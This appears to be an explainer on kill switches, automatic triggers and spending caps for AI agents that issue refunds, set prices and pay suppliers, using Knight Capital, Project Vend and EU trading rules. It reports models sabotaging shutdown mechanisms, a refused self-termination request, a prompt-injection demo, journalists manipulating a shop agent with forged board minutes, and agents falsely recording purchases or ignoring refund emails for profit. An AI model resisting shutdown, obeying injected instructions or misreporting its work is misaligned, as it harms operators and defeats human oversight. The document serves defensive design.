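# Kill switches and shutdown triggers for AI agents that handle refunds, prices and payments

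## What is a kill switch for an AI agent that handles money?

A kill switch for an AI agent is a mechanism outside the agent's control that stops the agent from acting until an authorised person restores it. An AI agent is a program in which a language model chooses actions and carries them out through software tools, with little or no human approval of each step. Some companies now let agents approve refunds, change prices or pay bills, and a faulty agent costs money for as long as it keeps running.

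Software companies do not agree on what the term covers. Okta, which sells identity software, applies it to a manual step that an administrator takes and that no signal sets off. In ServiceNow's *Kill Switch in Now Assist AI Agents* (2026), the same name belongs to a feature that automatically detects and halts agents running again and again on the same records. So the name alone does not tell a buyer whether a person has to notice the fault first. It helps to keep two parts separate: the kill switch, which does the stopping, and the trigger, a rule that trips the switch automatically when a measured signal crosses a threshold. (Engineers also use "trigger" for the event that starts an agent working, which is close to the opposite.)

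An imaginary online shop uses three agents, each with its own role. A role is a job with its own permissions, and the shop can give it to one or more agents. The refund agent reads complaints and approves refunds, the pricing agent changes prices in the catalogue, and the payments agent pays suppliers. On a normal day, the refund agent approves 12 refunds an hour averaging $60 each, for a total of about $720 an hour.

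Real shops could end up with something similar. In *Authorization Before Autonomy*, an opinion piece on agents in online retail, Patel (2026) writes that a pricing agent may modify discounts and a refund agent may approve exceptions outside policy, and that each action can look small while the total does real damage. The invented shop is less cautious than official advice. *Careful adoption of agentic AI services* (2026), by the Australian Signals Directorate and five partner agencies from the United States, Britain, Canada and New Zealand, recommends using agents only for low-risk and non-sensitive tasks, and paying suppliers hardly fits that description.

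### How a request becomes a refund

Suppose a customer of the invented shop writes that a $60 lamp arrived broken. The shop's program sends the message to a language model, along with a list of tools the model can call, such as one that looks up an order and one that issues a refund. The model returns a tool call, which is structured text that names the refund tool, the order and the amount. No money has moved at this point. According to OpenAI's *Function calling*, the application receives the tool call, runs its own code with the inputs, and sends the result back to the model, which then writes its reply. Anthropic, the maker of the Claude models, describes the same sequence and notes that the model cannot run the developer's code.

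To carry out the refund, the program needs a credential, which is a key or token that proves to another system who is making the request. The program sends the refund request with that credential to a receiving system. For a refund this is the shop's payment provider, for a price change it is the catalogue database, and for a supplier payment it is the bank. The credential does not have to pass through the model. GoCardless' *What we learned building the UK's first agentic bank payment* (2026) describes a live charity donation that the British payments company took through a chat agent. The business kept its access token on its own side and out of the text that the model reads.

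In *The Law of Stop*, the legal scholar Perez (2026) argues that a model's output becomes an action only through the program that runs the model, and that this program is conventional software. This makes a kill switch possible, because revoking a credential, closing an account or cutting a connection will stop the program, whatever the model produces.

The operator can also place a policy gate outside the model, a checkpoint that every tool call must pass through and that can block the call. A security specialist interviewed in IT Brew's *Why an AI ‘kill switch’ is complicated* recommends using this kind of gateway to monitor agents' tool calls and giving each agent a separate identity. The gate determines whether an action is authorized, which is separate from whether the model's proposal is sound. *Context Is Not Authority* (2026), a paper on financial agents, notes that a proposal can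 be relevant, fluent and factually correct and still lack authority under the current state of the system. For example, if someone has thrown the kill switch, the gate blocks a refund for a customer's broken lamp even if the lamp is really broken and the refund is fair.

However, Anthropic also describes tools that have usually finished running by the time the application sees the call. A gate in the shop's own program would usually be too late to stop them, so tools that move money should run on the operator's side.

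A kill switch is better kept outside the agent, because a stop command sent through the conversation can fail when the operator needs it and can work for someone with no right to use it. Perez reviews experiments in which Schlatter and colleagues ran more than 100,000 trials on thirteen models. Some models sabotaged a shutdown mechanism to finish a task, in up to 97% of runs, even when their instructions told them to allow shutdown. Moving that instruction into the system prompt, the standing instructions that an operator writes, made most models more likely to resist. These tests are contrived, and Perez notes that nobody has real-world base rates. In a benchmark of realistic, benign scenarios, the rate of resisting shutdown was roughly 16%. Another agent shut itself down, deleted its files and handed over administrative privileges because a stranger had changed his display name to match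 the owner's.

### Ending the process, blocking actions, reversing effects

"Stop the agent" can mean three different things, and a business that has arranged for one may wrongly believe it has all three.

The most literal kill switch ends the agent's process, meaning it shuts down the running program. This is often not enough. If the shop uses software that restarts crashed programs, as many operators do, the refund agent may be back within seconds. The agent may also have started sub-agents, which are helper agents that handle parts of the task. *Law at the Speed of AI* (2026), a paper on legal controls for agents, relays the point that stopping an agent may require intervention on each of them. In August 2026 the UK's National Cyber Security Centre advised organisations to make sure they can halt agents immediately. According to Infosecurity Magazine's *NCSC Urges Stronger Controls for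 Agentic AI Systems*, this includes restricting network access and communication with the infrastructure that runs the model.

A kill switch can also block the agent's actions before they take effect. The process may keep running and the model may keep producing tool calls, but the policy gate refuses them or the receiving systems reject the agent's credential. Cancelling the keys or tokens that prove an agent's identity is called credential revocation. *Law at the Speed of AI* proposes a scheme in which revoking a credential also invalidates every credential derived from it, including those of sub-agents, so nobody has to find and cancel each one. Blocking actions is the type of kill switch that matters most for money, because a refund agent that can only talk costs the shop very little. How quickly a block reaches every system is a separate engineering problem.

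A kill switch stops an agent but does not reverse what the agent has already done. An opinion article in Gulf News gives the hypothetical case of an agent that has sent a payment instruction to another system. Stopping the agent may not cancel that instruction, so staff have to find out whether the payment is pending, complete or still possible to stop. An in-flight action is a refund, payment or price change that has been sent but is not yet final when the switch trips. The Australian Signals Directorate and its partners list interruption during a task and reversibility after it as separate human controls. In *Setting up an AI agent correctly part 2*, published by the British accountants' body ICAEW, a contributor wants the ability both to stop an agent and to reverse its actions built into the workflow. Which transactions a business can recover depends mostly on the payment systems involved.

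### Refunds, prices and payments compared

The three kinds of action call for different responses once something has gone wrong. For the invented shop they compare roughly like this:

| | Refund | Price change | Supplier payment |
|---|---|---|---|
| How the loss builds | With each approval, and a faulty agent can approve many a minute | With each customer order at the wrong price | With each payment; there are fewer of them, but the sums are larger |
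| What the shop can undo | It can try to cancel a pending refund; after that it must recover the money from the customer | It can restore the price at once, but orders already placed remain | It can try to cancel a pending payment; after that it must ask the recipient for the money |
| Who bears the loss at first | The shop | The shop if the price is too low, customers if it is too high | Usually the shop |

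A complete block prevents an agent from making new refunds or payments, but it does not end the loss from a wrong price the agent has already set. Suppose a pricing agent marks a $60 lamp at $6 and customers order five a minute. The shop loses $270 a minute from that one change, even after the kill switch has tripped, until someone restores the old price.

Under American law, a shop has little reason to expect its bank to cover a mistaken payment. *Authorizing Agentic Payments* (2026), by the law firm Goodwin, explains that the rules for commercial payment orders let a bank and its customer agree on a commercially reasonable security procedure. If the bank follows it in good faith, the order generally binds the customer, even if the customer never authorised it. A customer that lets another person or an AI agent use its credentials is responsible for the resulting payments, unless the bank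 has received notice of a revocation or has breached its own security procedures. Stopping a payments agent therefore includes promptly notifying the bank, as well as switching off whatever the shop controls internally. The law is less settled on whether the shop could recover the loss from the company that supplied the agent, and Goodwin sees the main legal risk there, in disputes over whether an agent exceeded the authority its user gave it.

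### Manual switch, automatic trigger and hard cap

A manual switch is a kill switch that a person operates. An automatic trigger activates the same switch without a person. A hard cap is a limit, enforced in code, on what an agent may do alone, such as the largest refund it may approve. Unlike a kill switch, a hard cap leaves the agent running. It blocks a single action or sends it to a member of staff, and the agent carries on with the next customer.

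A cap on single refunds, a rule that counts refunds over time and a manual switch catch different faults. Suppose a shop caps single refunds at $200. A customer talks the refund agent into a $900 refund, and the cap blocks it before any money moves. Then a software fault makes the agent approve $60 refunds at 30 a minute. Each is under the cap, so only the rule that counts refunds over time will catch the pattern. The agent might also approve refunds at its ordinary pace and in ordinary amounts, but to people who never bought anything. That could trip neither the cap nor the rule, so a member of staff would have to become suspicious and use the manual switch.

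The Australian Signals Directorate and its partners recommend hard constraints that agents cannot override, protocols that automatically restrict an agent's permissions when it behaves unexpectedly, and live monitoring with the means to interrupt a task. Adding more triggers also raises the risk of a false trip, which is a shutdown set off by legitimate activity. For example, a product recall can produce a burst of proper refunds that sets off a trigger. The damage from a false trip depends partly on what the switch covers. A global switch stops every agent the operator runs, while a role-level switch stops only the agents in one role.

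### What a delay costs

A simple formula gives the money at stake between the start of a fault and the moment when the stop holds:

**loss = actions per minute × average value × (minutes to detect + minutes to decide + minutes to take effect) + in-flight actions**

Detection runs from the first wrong action until a person notices it or a monitor flags it. Deciding is the time from then until a person or a rule triggers the stop. Taking effect is the time from then until the agent can no longer act. The last term is the value of in-flight actions that still go through. To avoid counting a refund twice, the shop can count confirmed refunds in the first part of the formula and include in the last term only those it has sent but its payment provider has not yet confirmed.

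In the invented shop, a fault makes the refund agent approve 30 refunds a minute, 150 times the normal rate. At the usual average of $60 each, that is $1,800 a minute. If the shop stops the agent after 40 minutes, it has paid out 1,200 refunds, about $72,000, compared with 60 refunds and $3,600 if the shop stops it after two minutes. Both totals assume that no refunds are in flight when the agent is stopped.

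The 40 minutes might consist of eight to detect the fault, 30 to decide and two for the stop to take effect. Thirty minutes to decide is plausible. Gulf News reports that OpenAI gives responders to its most severe monitoring alerts 30 minutes from the first call to show that an alert is false; if they cannot, the activity must be paused. That rule was not written for a shop's refunds, but it usefully makes a pause the default. At $1,800 a minute, a 30-minute wait would still cost the shop $54,000, three quarters of the whole loss. An automatic trigger can cut the deciding time to nearly zero, which here saves far more than speeding up the two-minute shutdown could.

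The faster the switch works, the larger the share of the loss that comes from in-flight actions. Suppose another 25 refunds, worth $1,500 in total, are already in progress when the stop takes effect, and all of them go through. They add about 2% to the loss if the stop comes after 40 minutes, but about 42% if it comes after two minutes.

The formula is rough. It assumes a steady rate, but a real fault may speed up or come in bursts. It also counts every refund as a loss, although some customers may have been owed the money and others may repay it. It is better for comparing designs, or for deciding which delay to shorten first, than for predicting the actual loss.

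## What have past failures shown about stopping automated systems?

On 1 August 2012 the American stockbroker Knight Capital lost more than $460 million after a faulty program traded for about 45 minutes while staff looked for the cause. The program contained no AI, but the case is useful for designing kill switches because the regulator published a detailed account of the controls Knight had and why none of them stopped the program. There is much less published evidence on AI agents that set prices or approve refunds, and most of it comes from experiments.

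### How Knight Capital's orders got out of control

The US Securities and Exchange Commission (SEC), which regulates the country's stock markets, said the fault lay in SMARS, a program that sent Knight's orders to the exchanges (*In the Matter of Knight Capital Americas LLC*, 2013). SMARS took a customer's order, the "parent", and sent out smaller "child" orders until it had bought or sold the full amount.

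SMARS still contained Power Peg, a feature Knight had stopped using in 2003. Originally, a counter added up the shares Power Peg had traded and stopped the child orders once the parent order was full. In 2005 Knight moved the counter to an earlier point in the program and did not retest Power Peg. After that, Power Peg would keep sending orders if switched on.

In 2012 Knight wrote new code for a New York Stock Exchange programme for small investors' orders, which was due to start on 1 August. The new code was intended to replace Power Peg and reused the flag that had once activated it. Staff began installing the code in stages on the eight SMARS servers on 27 July, but a technician missed one. No second person checked the installation, and Knight had no written rule requiring such a check.

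When the market opened at 9:30, seven servers worked properly. On the eighth, the flag started Power Peg, which kept sending child orders for parent orders that had already been filled. Another part of Knight's system had recorded the fills, but SMARS did not receive this information. SMARS turned 212 customer orders into millions of child orders, which led to over 4 million trades in 154 stocks. Knight ended up with about $3.5 billion of unwanted shares and had sold about $3.15 billion of shares it did not own.

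### Why nothing stopped them

The first warning came at 8:01, 89 minutes before the market opened, when an internal system began emailing a group of staff. The 97 emails named SMARS and described an error as "Power Peg disabled". Knight had not designed these messages as alerts, and staff generally did not review them. Nobody acted on them before the opening or used them afterwards to find the fault.

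Soon after trading began, senior staff noticed a large volume of positions building up in the "33 Account", which held, among other things, trades that Knight's systems could not match to a customer's order. The account had a $2 million limit, but Knight had not linked it to any automatic control, so exceeding it did not stop any trades. Knight built up about $6.65 billion in unwanted positions over those 45 minutes, an average pace that would have taken the account past $2 million in less than a second.

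Staff watched the positions through a tool called PMON, which showed trades only after they happened and could not block new ones. PMON sent no automatic alerts about the firm's exposure and did not display the limits, so staff had to know them already. It also lagged when trading was heavy, and some of its reports that morning were inaccurate. Because the 33 Account mixed positions from several sources, staff could not quickly tell where the new ones came from.

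Knight had a price limit in SMARS, which capped orders at 9.5% above or below the best market price when SMARS received the parent order. The limit did not apply to orders received before the opening and intended for the opening auction, which included all 212 orders. Even if it had applied, it would have done little until prices had moved a long way, and the SEC reported moves of more than 10% in only 37 of the stocks. A price limit does not stop a program from repeatedly sending a child order at an ordinary price, just as a cap on single refunds does not stop an agent from repeatedly issuing refunds below the cap.

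Knight spent most of the 45 minutes deciding what to do. It had no procedure for halting SMARS when it behaved abnormally, and its technology staff had no clear guidance on when to disconnect a faulty system from the market. They looked for the cause while orders kept going out. In one attempted fix, they removed the new code from the seven servers where it worked. Those servers still had Power Peg, so new orders carrying the flag started it there too.

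Knight's loss averaged about $10 million a minute. At that rate, disconnecting after five minutes would have limited it to roughly $50 million. This is a rough estimate, because the final loss depended on the prices at which Knight closed its positions.

### What the SEC's rule required

The SEC already had a rule aimed at this kind of failure. It adopted Rule 15c3-5, the market access rule, in 2010, and brokers had to start complying in July 2011. The rule does not apply to shops, but each part has a rough equivalent in the invented shop:

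| What the rule asks of a broker | What Knight lacked | Rough equivalent in the invented shop |
|---|---|---|
| Block orders that would take a customer or the whole firm past a preset credit or capital limit | A firm-wide limit linked to the entry of orders | An hourly total for refunds, which the policy gate checks before each one |
| Block orders that look wrong in price or size, singly or over a short period, or that look like duplicates | An adequate check at the last point before the market | A gate that refuses a second full refund on the same order |
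| Maintain written controls and supervisory procedures | A complete description of its controls, and guidance for staff during an incident | A page stating who may stop the agents, and when |
| Review at least once a year whether the controls work | Reviews that considered a malfunction in SMARS | A yearly look at what each agent could do if it went wrong |
| Have the chief executive certify each year that the controls comply | A valid certificate: the 2012 one said only that Knight had "processes" to comply | A named director's signature on the results of the review |

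Knight broke all five parts. The SEC (2013) announced a settlement in which Knight would pay a $12 million penalty, and said this was its first case under the rule. Knight neither admitted nor denied the findings, so the published account is the regulator's version of events.

Knight had reviewed its controls before the failure. In its first review, it mostly listed the existing controls and confirmed that they worked as intended, but did not consider what would happen if SMARS itself malfunctioned. In October 2011, one of Knight's trading desks kept using test data after a weekend exercise, and the firm lost nearly $7.5 million. Knight fixed the system involved but did not broadly consider whether other systems could also send erroneous orders.

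A kill switch could have helped, but the SEC concluded that a simple second check of the installation could have prevented the whole event. That check would have cost far less than stopping SMARS at 9:31.

### What happened when AI agents ran a shop

Anthropic's *Project Vend* (2025) is one of the fullest records of an AI agent with control over prices. In the experiment, Anthropic and Andon Labs, a company that evaluates AI systems, had a Claude model run a small shop in Anthropic's San Francisco office. In the first phase, the agent chose the stock, set prices at the checkout and dealt with customers, who were Anthropic employees, over the workplace chat program Slack.

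Anthropic reports that an AI agent running a shop lost money. The agent quoted prices for metal cubes without researching them and sold them below cost. Customers talked it into handing out discount codes, and it gave some items away. For a time it told people to send payments to an account it had made up. When an employee questioned a 25% staff discount in a shop where nearly all the customers were staff, the agent said it would drop discount codes, but it was offering them again within days. Persuading an agent to behave better is evidently a poor substitute for setting a limit it cannot change.

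For the second phase, Anthropic used newer models and better tools, and added another agent as "chief executive" to supervise the shopkeeper. Loss-making weeks largely disappeared. Discounts fell by about 80% and giveaways by half, but refunds tripled and store credits doubled. The supervisor refused over a hundred requests for lenient treatment of customers but approved about eight times as many. Anthropic suspects that the shop made money despite the supervisor, which ran on the same underlying model as the shopkeeper and had many of the same blind spots.

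A trigger that counted only discounts would have shown a great improvement over this period, even though the agent had replaced some discounts with refunds and credits. A shop is better off counting all three together. Anthropic found that making the agent follow procedures, such as checking costs and delivery times before quoting a price, was among its most effective changes. Anthropic also kept the agent away from the payment interface, so a human always checked purchases.

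In November 2025 *The Wall Street Journal* ran the shop in its newsroom for three weeks, as its columnist Joanna Stern describes in an article carried by the Greek newspaper To Vima. The agent followed its rules while only a few people had access, but then nearly 70 journalists joined the chat. One invented a company rule and demanded that the agent stop charging for goods, and the agent cut all prices to zero. It also bought a PlayStation 5 and gave it away, and by then it was more than $1,000 in the red. A second version, with a supervising agent, resisted until a reporter produced forged minutes of a board meeting that suspended the supervisor's authority. The supervisor accepted the minutes, and all prices went back to zero.

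The journalists were trying to break the system, and Anthropic said the model had fewer guardrails than the models it offers to users. Ordinary customers would probably each do less damage. However, a price floor in code can easily block a price of zero, and a forged document cannot override it. The supervising agent was a weaker safeguard because the same people could try to manipulate it with the same methods.

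Andon Labs has since moved on to a physical shop, Andon Market in San Francisco, where an agent decides what to sell and how much to charge, according to Bloomberg's *An AI Agent Takes Over a Store and Orders Too Many Candles* (2026). The company's co-founder, who is not a neutral judge, told Fortune that he doubts humans could do much better than the vending-machine agent. *Anthropic’s office launched an AI-run vending machine* (Lichtenberg, 2026) also describes a trial in which about 25 Fortune journalists sent requests to a purchasing agent. The agent lost track of several orders, recorded items as obtained when they were not, and then ordered everything the night before the deadline. When a journalist asked it to terminate itself and hand control to a human, it refused. The refusal may have been right, because the request came through a chat from someone who was not the operator.

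Agents can also fail by paying too little. TechRepublic's *Claude Opus 5 Vending Test Shows Profit-Driven AI Risks* (2026) reports on a simulation in which Andon Labs told models to make more money than their rivals. Claude Opus 5 paid out $8.54 in refunds across six runs, compared with $655 for GPT-5.6 Sol. In one run, its reasoning was that ignoring refund emails would save money and carry no clear penalty. The goal encouraged this. Epoch AI, a research organisation, describes a related test, Vending-Bench 2, which includes customers' refund demands but scores an agent only on its year-end bank balance. A trigger for excessive refunds would never trip on such an agent, so a shop may also want an alert when refunds fall unusually low.

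### How well agents follow refund rules

The experiments show what can go wrong, but not how often. The closest available measure of that is τ-bench, a family of benchmarks in which an agent deals with simulated customers and has to follow a company's written policy. Under the airline rules in *τ²-Bench* (2025), for example, the agent may offer a $100 certificate per passenger for a cancelled flight, but only to eligible customers who complain, and only after confirming the facts. *MAD-OPD* (2026), a paper on training models, explains that the final state of the database must exactly match the correct one. An agent that handles the conversation well but changes the wrong booking gets no credit. *Towards a Science of AI Agent Reliability* (2026) considers the benchmark well suited to measuring broken rules because its policies on refunds and fees are explicit.

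Claude Fable 5 had the highest airline score listed by OpenRouter on 22 October 2026, at 80.2%. OpenRouter, which gives developers access to many companies' models, uses the test mainly to compare the providers that run the models, so this may not be the best achievable result. Sierra, the company behind τ-bench, says that leading models routinely score above 80% on the airline, retail and telecom tasks.

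A failure rate of about 20% does not mean that one refund in five is wrong, because the agent may fail by leaving something undone, which costs the company nothing at first. Some failures may also result from flaws in the benchmark. *When Should Service Agents Reconsider?* (2026) cites findings that small ambiguities in the policy rules can change whether a run counts as a success. Sierra included fixes to the older tasks when it released the benchmark's successor, τ³-bench.

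Scores are much lower when the agent has to find the relevant policy in a large collection of company documents. In March 2026 the best model on these newer tasks, GPT-5.2, passed 25.5% of them on the first try and 9.3% on all four tries. Giving it the right documents raised the first-try figure only to about 40%. By May GPT-5.5 had reached 37.4% and 20.6% on those measures, according to a summary of Sierra's results by ZenML, which maintains a database of case studies.

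If every task were equally hard for GPT-5.5, its 37.4% success rate in the May figures would give only about a 2% chance of four successes in a row. The May figure for four in a row is ten times that, so the model must handle some tasks reliably and fail at others nearly every time. A refund agent with the same pattern would make the same mistake whenever a certain kind of case came up, and customers could learn which kind.

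Models also differ widely in how well they recognise abuse. One task in *Argo-Bench* (2026) is to find the couriers and partner accounts behind suspicious refunds for orders that supposedly never arrived. Claude Opus 5.5 and Claude Sonnet 5.5 each scored 99, GPT-6 Astra scored 49, and no other listed model scored above 28. If nobody banned the guilty accounts, the continuing refunds would come to about $159,000. The innocent accounts bring in about $15.5 million of profit margin, so an agent that banned everyone out of caution would do nearly a hundred times as much damage as the fraud.

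Some mistakes never show up as a transaction. *Argo-Bench* grades what the agent files, while *An Alignment Benchmark for Enterprise Agents on Era by Eon* (2026) checks whether its replies are true. In one task, the user asks for a goodwill credit that the agent has no tool to issue, so a reply confirming the credit is false. In another, a reply is wrong if it says the agent has passed a refund request to the finance department when it has not. Like the false purchase notes in the Fortune trial, these tasks are a reason to measure refunds from the payment provider's records rather than the agent's own reports.

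### How thin the public record is

None of these accounts documents an AI agent costing a named company money through wrong refunds, discounts or payments to ordinary customers. The largest loss reported with a figure is the newsroom's, at about $1,000. Examples of a kill switch being used on a pricing agent are also easiest to find in staged demonstrations. *Your company’s AI could delete everything in 9 seconds* (Lichtenberg, 2026) describes a ServiceNow demonstration in which a simulated alert showed a hidden instruction telling an agent to ignore its pricing rules, set shipping to $1 and leave the change out of the log. An executive pressed one button, and the system revoked the agent's permissions.

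Stories also circulate about refund agents that lost large sums for unnamed companies, but outsiders cannot check them. The lack of confirmed cases does not show that real losses are rare, because a shop that loses $72,000 to its own refund agent may have every reason to keep quiet. The Knight failure is public in such detail because a regulator investigated it.

### What carries over from trading to AI agents

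Knight had no control that compared the orders leaving SMARS with the orders entering it. A shop can make the same comparison by matching refunds to requests. Suppose the invented shop normally receives 15 refund requests an hour, and a fault makes the agent approve 30 refunds a minute. A gate that allows no more than one refund per request would block nearly all of them, and the shop wouldn't have to decide how many refunds are too many.

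Permission to stop before anyone knows the cause matters even more with AI agents. Knight's engineers could in principle trace the fault to a flag and a missed server, but a language model's error may have no cause that specific to find. In spring 2025 the Project Vend shopkeeper claimed for a time to be a person in a blue blazer, and Anthropic says it does not understand exactly why. A business that insists on a diagnosis before stopping an agent could wait a very long time. Knight's failed repair is also a reason not to swap in an older model or older instructions while the agent is still running.

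The comparison with Knight is weakest when an agent's errors look like ordinary decisions. A computer could have identified Knight's surplus orders by checking whether the parent orders were already full. A customer who lies to get a refund has a real order, claims the right amount and gives a sensible reason. Suppose 4 of the invented shop's usual 12 refunds an hour go to people whose goods arrived in perfect condition. The shop loses $240 an hour, but neither the number of refunds nor a comparison with requests shows anything odd. After twelve and a half days of round-the-clock trading, it has lost $72,000, the same amount that the runaway agent cost in 40 minutes. Staff would have to check a sample of the decisions against evidence such as photographs or returned goods, though they would have days to do this rather than the minutes Knight had.

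Unlike Knight, a refund agent also has opponents, because it deals all day with people who gain from its mistakes and can tell others what worked. Mistaken refunds are also harder to recover than trading losses. Knight lost about 7% of the value of the positions it had built up, because shares can be resold or bought back. A shop that has refunded the wrong people has nothing to sell and recovers only what it can persuade or force them to return.

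## How much should one switch stop, and who may use it?

When the market opened on the morning of Knight Capital's failure, seven of the firm's eight servers were working properly. If staff had known which one was faulty, they could have disconnected it and kept trading. Since they didn't know, the safe course was to disconnect all eight. A business with several AI agents faces a similar choice. A switch that stops every agent works even if nobody has found the faulty one, but it also halts healthy work, and staff may hesitate to use a switch that shuts down the whole business.

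### Four sizes of stop

An operator can stop one type of action, one agent, one role or everything. In the invented shop, the four levels compare like this:

| Level | What it needs | What keeps running | What it costs |
|---|---|---|---|
| One action type, such as refunds | A policy gate that can refuse one kind of tool call, and a queue where staff pick up the requests | The agent still answers customers and looks up orders | Customers wait longer, and the agent may give money away by another route |
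| One agent | An identity and a credential that belong to that agent alone | Other agents in the same role | Little, unless the other agents have the same fault |
| One role | Credentials that no other role uses, and a list of what depends on the role | The other roles | Staff take over the whole job |
| Everything | A complete list of the shop's agents | Staff and ordinary software | All the agents' work stops, healthy or not |

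Blocking one type of action disturbs customers least. *Kill Switch (AI)*, a glossary entry from the security vendor PointGuard AI, describes this kind of block as stopping specific tools or data sources without disabling the agent. The agent may find a substitute, as the Project Vend shopkeeper did when it replaced some discounts with refunds and credits. If the invented shop blocks only the refund tool, the refund agent may still hand out store credit, discount codes or free replacements, so the block should cover every tool that gives customers something of value. The agent also needs something true to tell customers, such as that a member of staff will look at the request. Otherwise it may confirm a refund it can no longer issue.

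Stopping one agent makes sense when several share a role and only one has a fault. Suppose the shop runs four copies of the refund agent, and one is following a hidden instruction from a customer's email. Stopping that copy ends the problem. But if the instructions that all four share contain a mistake, stopping one achieves almost nothing, because the shop's software will pass its requests to the other three.

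Several companies now sell switches that stop a single agent. JetStream Security says its product can stop one agent without stopping others because each agent's authority comes from its own entitlements (Help Net Security, *JetStream Security enables on-demand shutdown of compromised AI agents*). MuleSoft, which makes software for connecting business systems, documents a "quarantine" that cuts a flagged agent off from every model proxy (a relay between agents and the language model) that uses its kill-switch policy. An administrator has to apply the policy to each proxy separately, and the quarantine doesn't block access through proxies without it.

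For most faults, it makes sense for one switch to stop all the agents in a role, because they usually share instructions, tools and policy documents, and so share any mistakes in them. Before relying on a role-level switch, the shop should write down which other agents, programs and staff use the role's output, and what each should do when that output stops.

A global switch is for faults that staff cannot trace to one agent, or that all the agents may share, such as a bad update to the language model behind them. TechTarget's *Why businesses need an AI agent kill switch* describes the manual button on an agent dashboard as a last resort that typically causes a complete, global stop. A shop that has only this button must either stop every agent or do nothing. Ariel Parnes of the security company Mitiga told Cybernews, in *CrowdStrike says it’s now able to shut down rogue AI agents*, that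 the hard part is knowing in time which agent to stop. That difficulty is a good reason to keep a global switch.

Finer levels of shutdown take preparation. Brian Trzupek of DigiCert, a digital security company, advised in IT Brew that companies list all their agents, divide them into small groups and give each agent workload an identity whose access they can revoke. Anthony (2026), in *ServiceNow says AI agent kill switches need business context*, reports a similar view from ServiceNow, that the response should depend on the risk, the agent's permissions and the business process it supports.

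### Why a shared credential defeats a narrow stop

A payment provider identifies who sent a request by the credential used. If two agents share a credential, the provider cannot tell their requests apart, so the shop cannot stop just one agent at the provider's end, and revoking the credential stops both.

Suppose the invented shop has a single key for its payment provider. The refund agent uses it to send refunds, and the website uses it to take card payments. If the agent starts approving 30 refunds a minute, revoking the key stops the refunds but also closes the checkout. With separate keys, the shop could stop the refunds and keep selling lamps.

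The shop's own policy gate may still be able to block the refund agent's calls without blocking other agents, but only if those calls pass through the gate and it can reliably identify which agent sent them. The gate can't stop an agent that has obtained the shared key and can reach the provider directly. If each agent has separate credentials, the shop can also cut off the refund agent alone by revoking its credentials at the provider.

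Shutting off an agent is riskier when it uses an employee's login. PYMNTS's *CrowdStrike Lets Security Teams Kill Rogue AI Agents* points out that an agent that pays a supplier twice does so with a real employee or system login. This looks to security tools like an authorised user doing an authorised task. Cancelling an employee's login may also lock out the employee, who could be the person best placed to repair the damage. The logs will not show which payments were the employee's and which were the agent's.

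### What European rules ask of trading firms

Trading firms in the European Union have had to solve this problem since well before AI agents. The European Commission's *Commission Delegated Regulation (EU) 2017/589* (2017), known in the industry as RTS 6, covers investment firms that trade by algorithm. Article 12 requires "kill functionality", which has three parts:

- As an emergency measure, the firm must be able to cancel immediately any or all of its unexecuted orders, on any or all of the trading venues it is connected to.
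- This includes orders that come from individual traders, trading desks and, where applicable, clients.
- The firm must be able to identify which algorithm, and which trader, desk or client, is responsible for each order it has sent.

The first requirement depends on the last, because a firm can't cancel one algorithm's orders and leave the rest alone unless it knows which orders that algorithm sent.

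The European Securities and Markets Authority (ESMA), the EU's markets regulator, said in *Kill functionality* (2017) that a firm with several trading systems need not connect them through a single piece of software so that one button can cancel everything. The firm's kill functionality can combine switches with procedures that staff follow. But the firm should be able to withdraw all orders, or any subset of them, immediately through a single decision.

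A small shop can copy this fairly cheaply. Its payment provider, catalogue database and bank are separate systems, and one button that reaches all three would be expensive to build. Instead, the shop needs one person who can decide, and a written list of the switches that staff then use without asking anyone else. It also needs to label every refund with the agent that approved it, so that staff can find, for example, every pending refund from agent 3 since two o'clock and try to cancel them.

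Article 12 deals only with orders already sent. If a firm cancelled those but left the algorithm running, it would soon send more. Article 14 therefore requires arrangements to shut down the algorithm or trading system where appropriate, and another way to manage the remaining orders and positions. The shutdown must not itself create disorderly trading. For the shop, the equivalent risk is that a stop leaves customers with half-finished orders.

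### Ceilings and slower rates

Most bad refunds do not justify stopping anything except the refund itself. Aldridge and Krawciw (2026), in *AI Governance for Institutional Readiness in Finance*, propose a control they call bounded action authority. Under this rule, an agent acts alone only if the value of the action is at or below a ceiling for that situation:

**act alone only if: value of the action ≤ ceiling for the situation**

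The hard cap varies with the circumstances. The invented shop might set it at $200 when the carrier has scanned the returned parcel, $60 when the customer has sent a photograph of the damage, and zero when the customer says the parcel never arrived. Code outside the model should use the shop's records to determine which situation applies. If the agent decides, a customer can persuade it to apply the $200 cap.

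A ceiling applies all the time, even when no one has noticed a fault. A kill switch does nothing until a person or an automatic trigger trips it, and then it blocks even a $5 refund that is plainly owed. But a ceiling alone would not stop the runaway agent from issuing $60 refunds.

Ceilings work better together with a limit on speed, because the two set a maximum loss:

**maximum loss per minute = refunds allowed per minute × ceiling**

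At 30 refunds a minute and a flat ceiling of $200, the invented shop could lose up to $6,000 a minute. If the policy gate lets through only one refund a minute, the maximum falls to $200. The usual rate is 12 an hour, so customers would rarely notice. In the 40-minute fault from the earlier example, the agent would have paid out 40 refunds of $60, or $2,400, instead of $72,000. A slower rate buys time in which to find the fault, although it also delays proper refunds after a product recall. (Rules that add up refunds over longer periods are a separate control, and they are needed to catch a customer who splits one large claim into several small ones.)

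RTS 6 has a stricter version of the speed limit, which requires firms to count how many times they have applied an algorithmic strategy. After a set number of repetitions, the system shuts off until a designated member of staff turns it back on.

### Asking a person first

An action above the ceiling usually goes to a member of staff for approval. That person can catch a mistake before any money moves, even one that nobody foresaw when writing the rules. Stanford Law School's *Kill Switches Don’t Work If the Agent Writes the Policy* distinguishes reviewing what an agent has done from gating what it may do. The difference matters a lot for refunds because the money is hard to recover.

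People can also get evidence that an agent may lack or misread. An employee can phone the customer, or go to the warehouse and look at the returned lamp.

The main objection to requiring human approval is that people cannot give every request enough attention. Rubrik (2026), a data security company, argues that distracted users will approve long sequences of commands they do not fully understand, and that security teams cannot review thousands of agents around the clock. Rubrik sells automated protection, so it has an interest in this conclusion, but the arithmetic supports it. If each of the shop's 15 refund requests an hour takes two minutes to check, one employee spends half of every hour on them. If a faulty agent proposes 30 refunds a minute, one hour's requests take 60 hours to check. Approval does protect the shop, because no money leaves unless somebody clicks "approve", but an employee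 facing 1,800 requests will be tempted to click without reading.

In a January survey of 418 IT and security professionals by the Cloud Security Alliance, an industry body, 38% said their companies wait for a person's approval when an agent steps outside its job, PYMNTS reports. Only 11% said they block the agent automatically, and 24% said they just log what it did.

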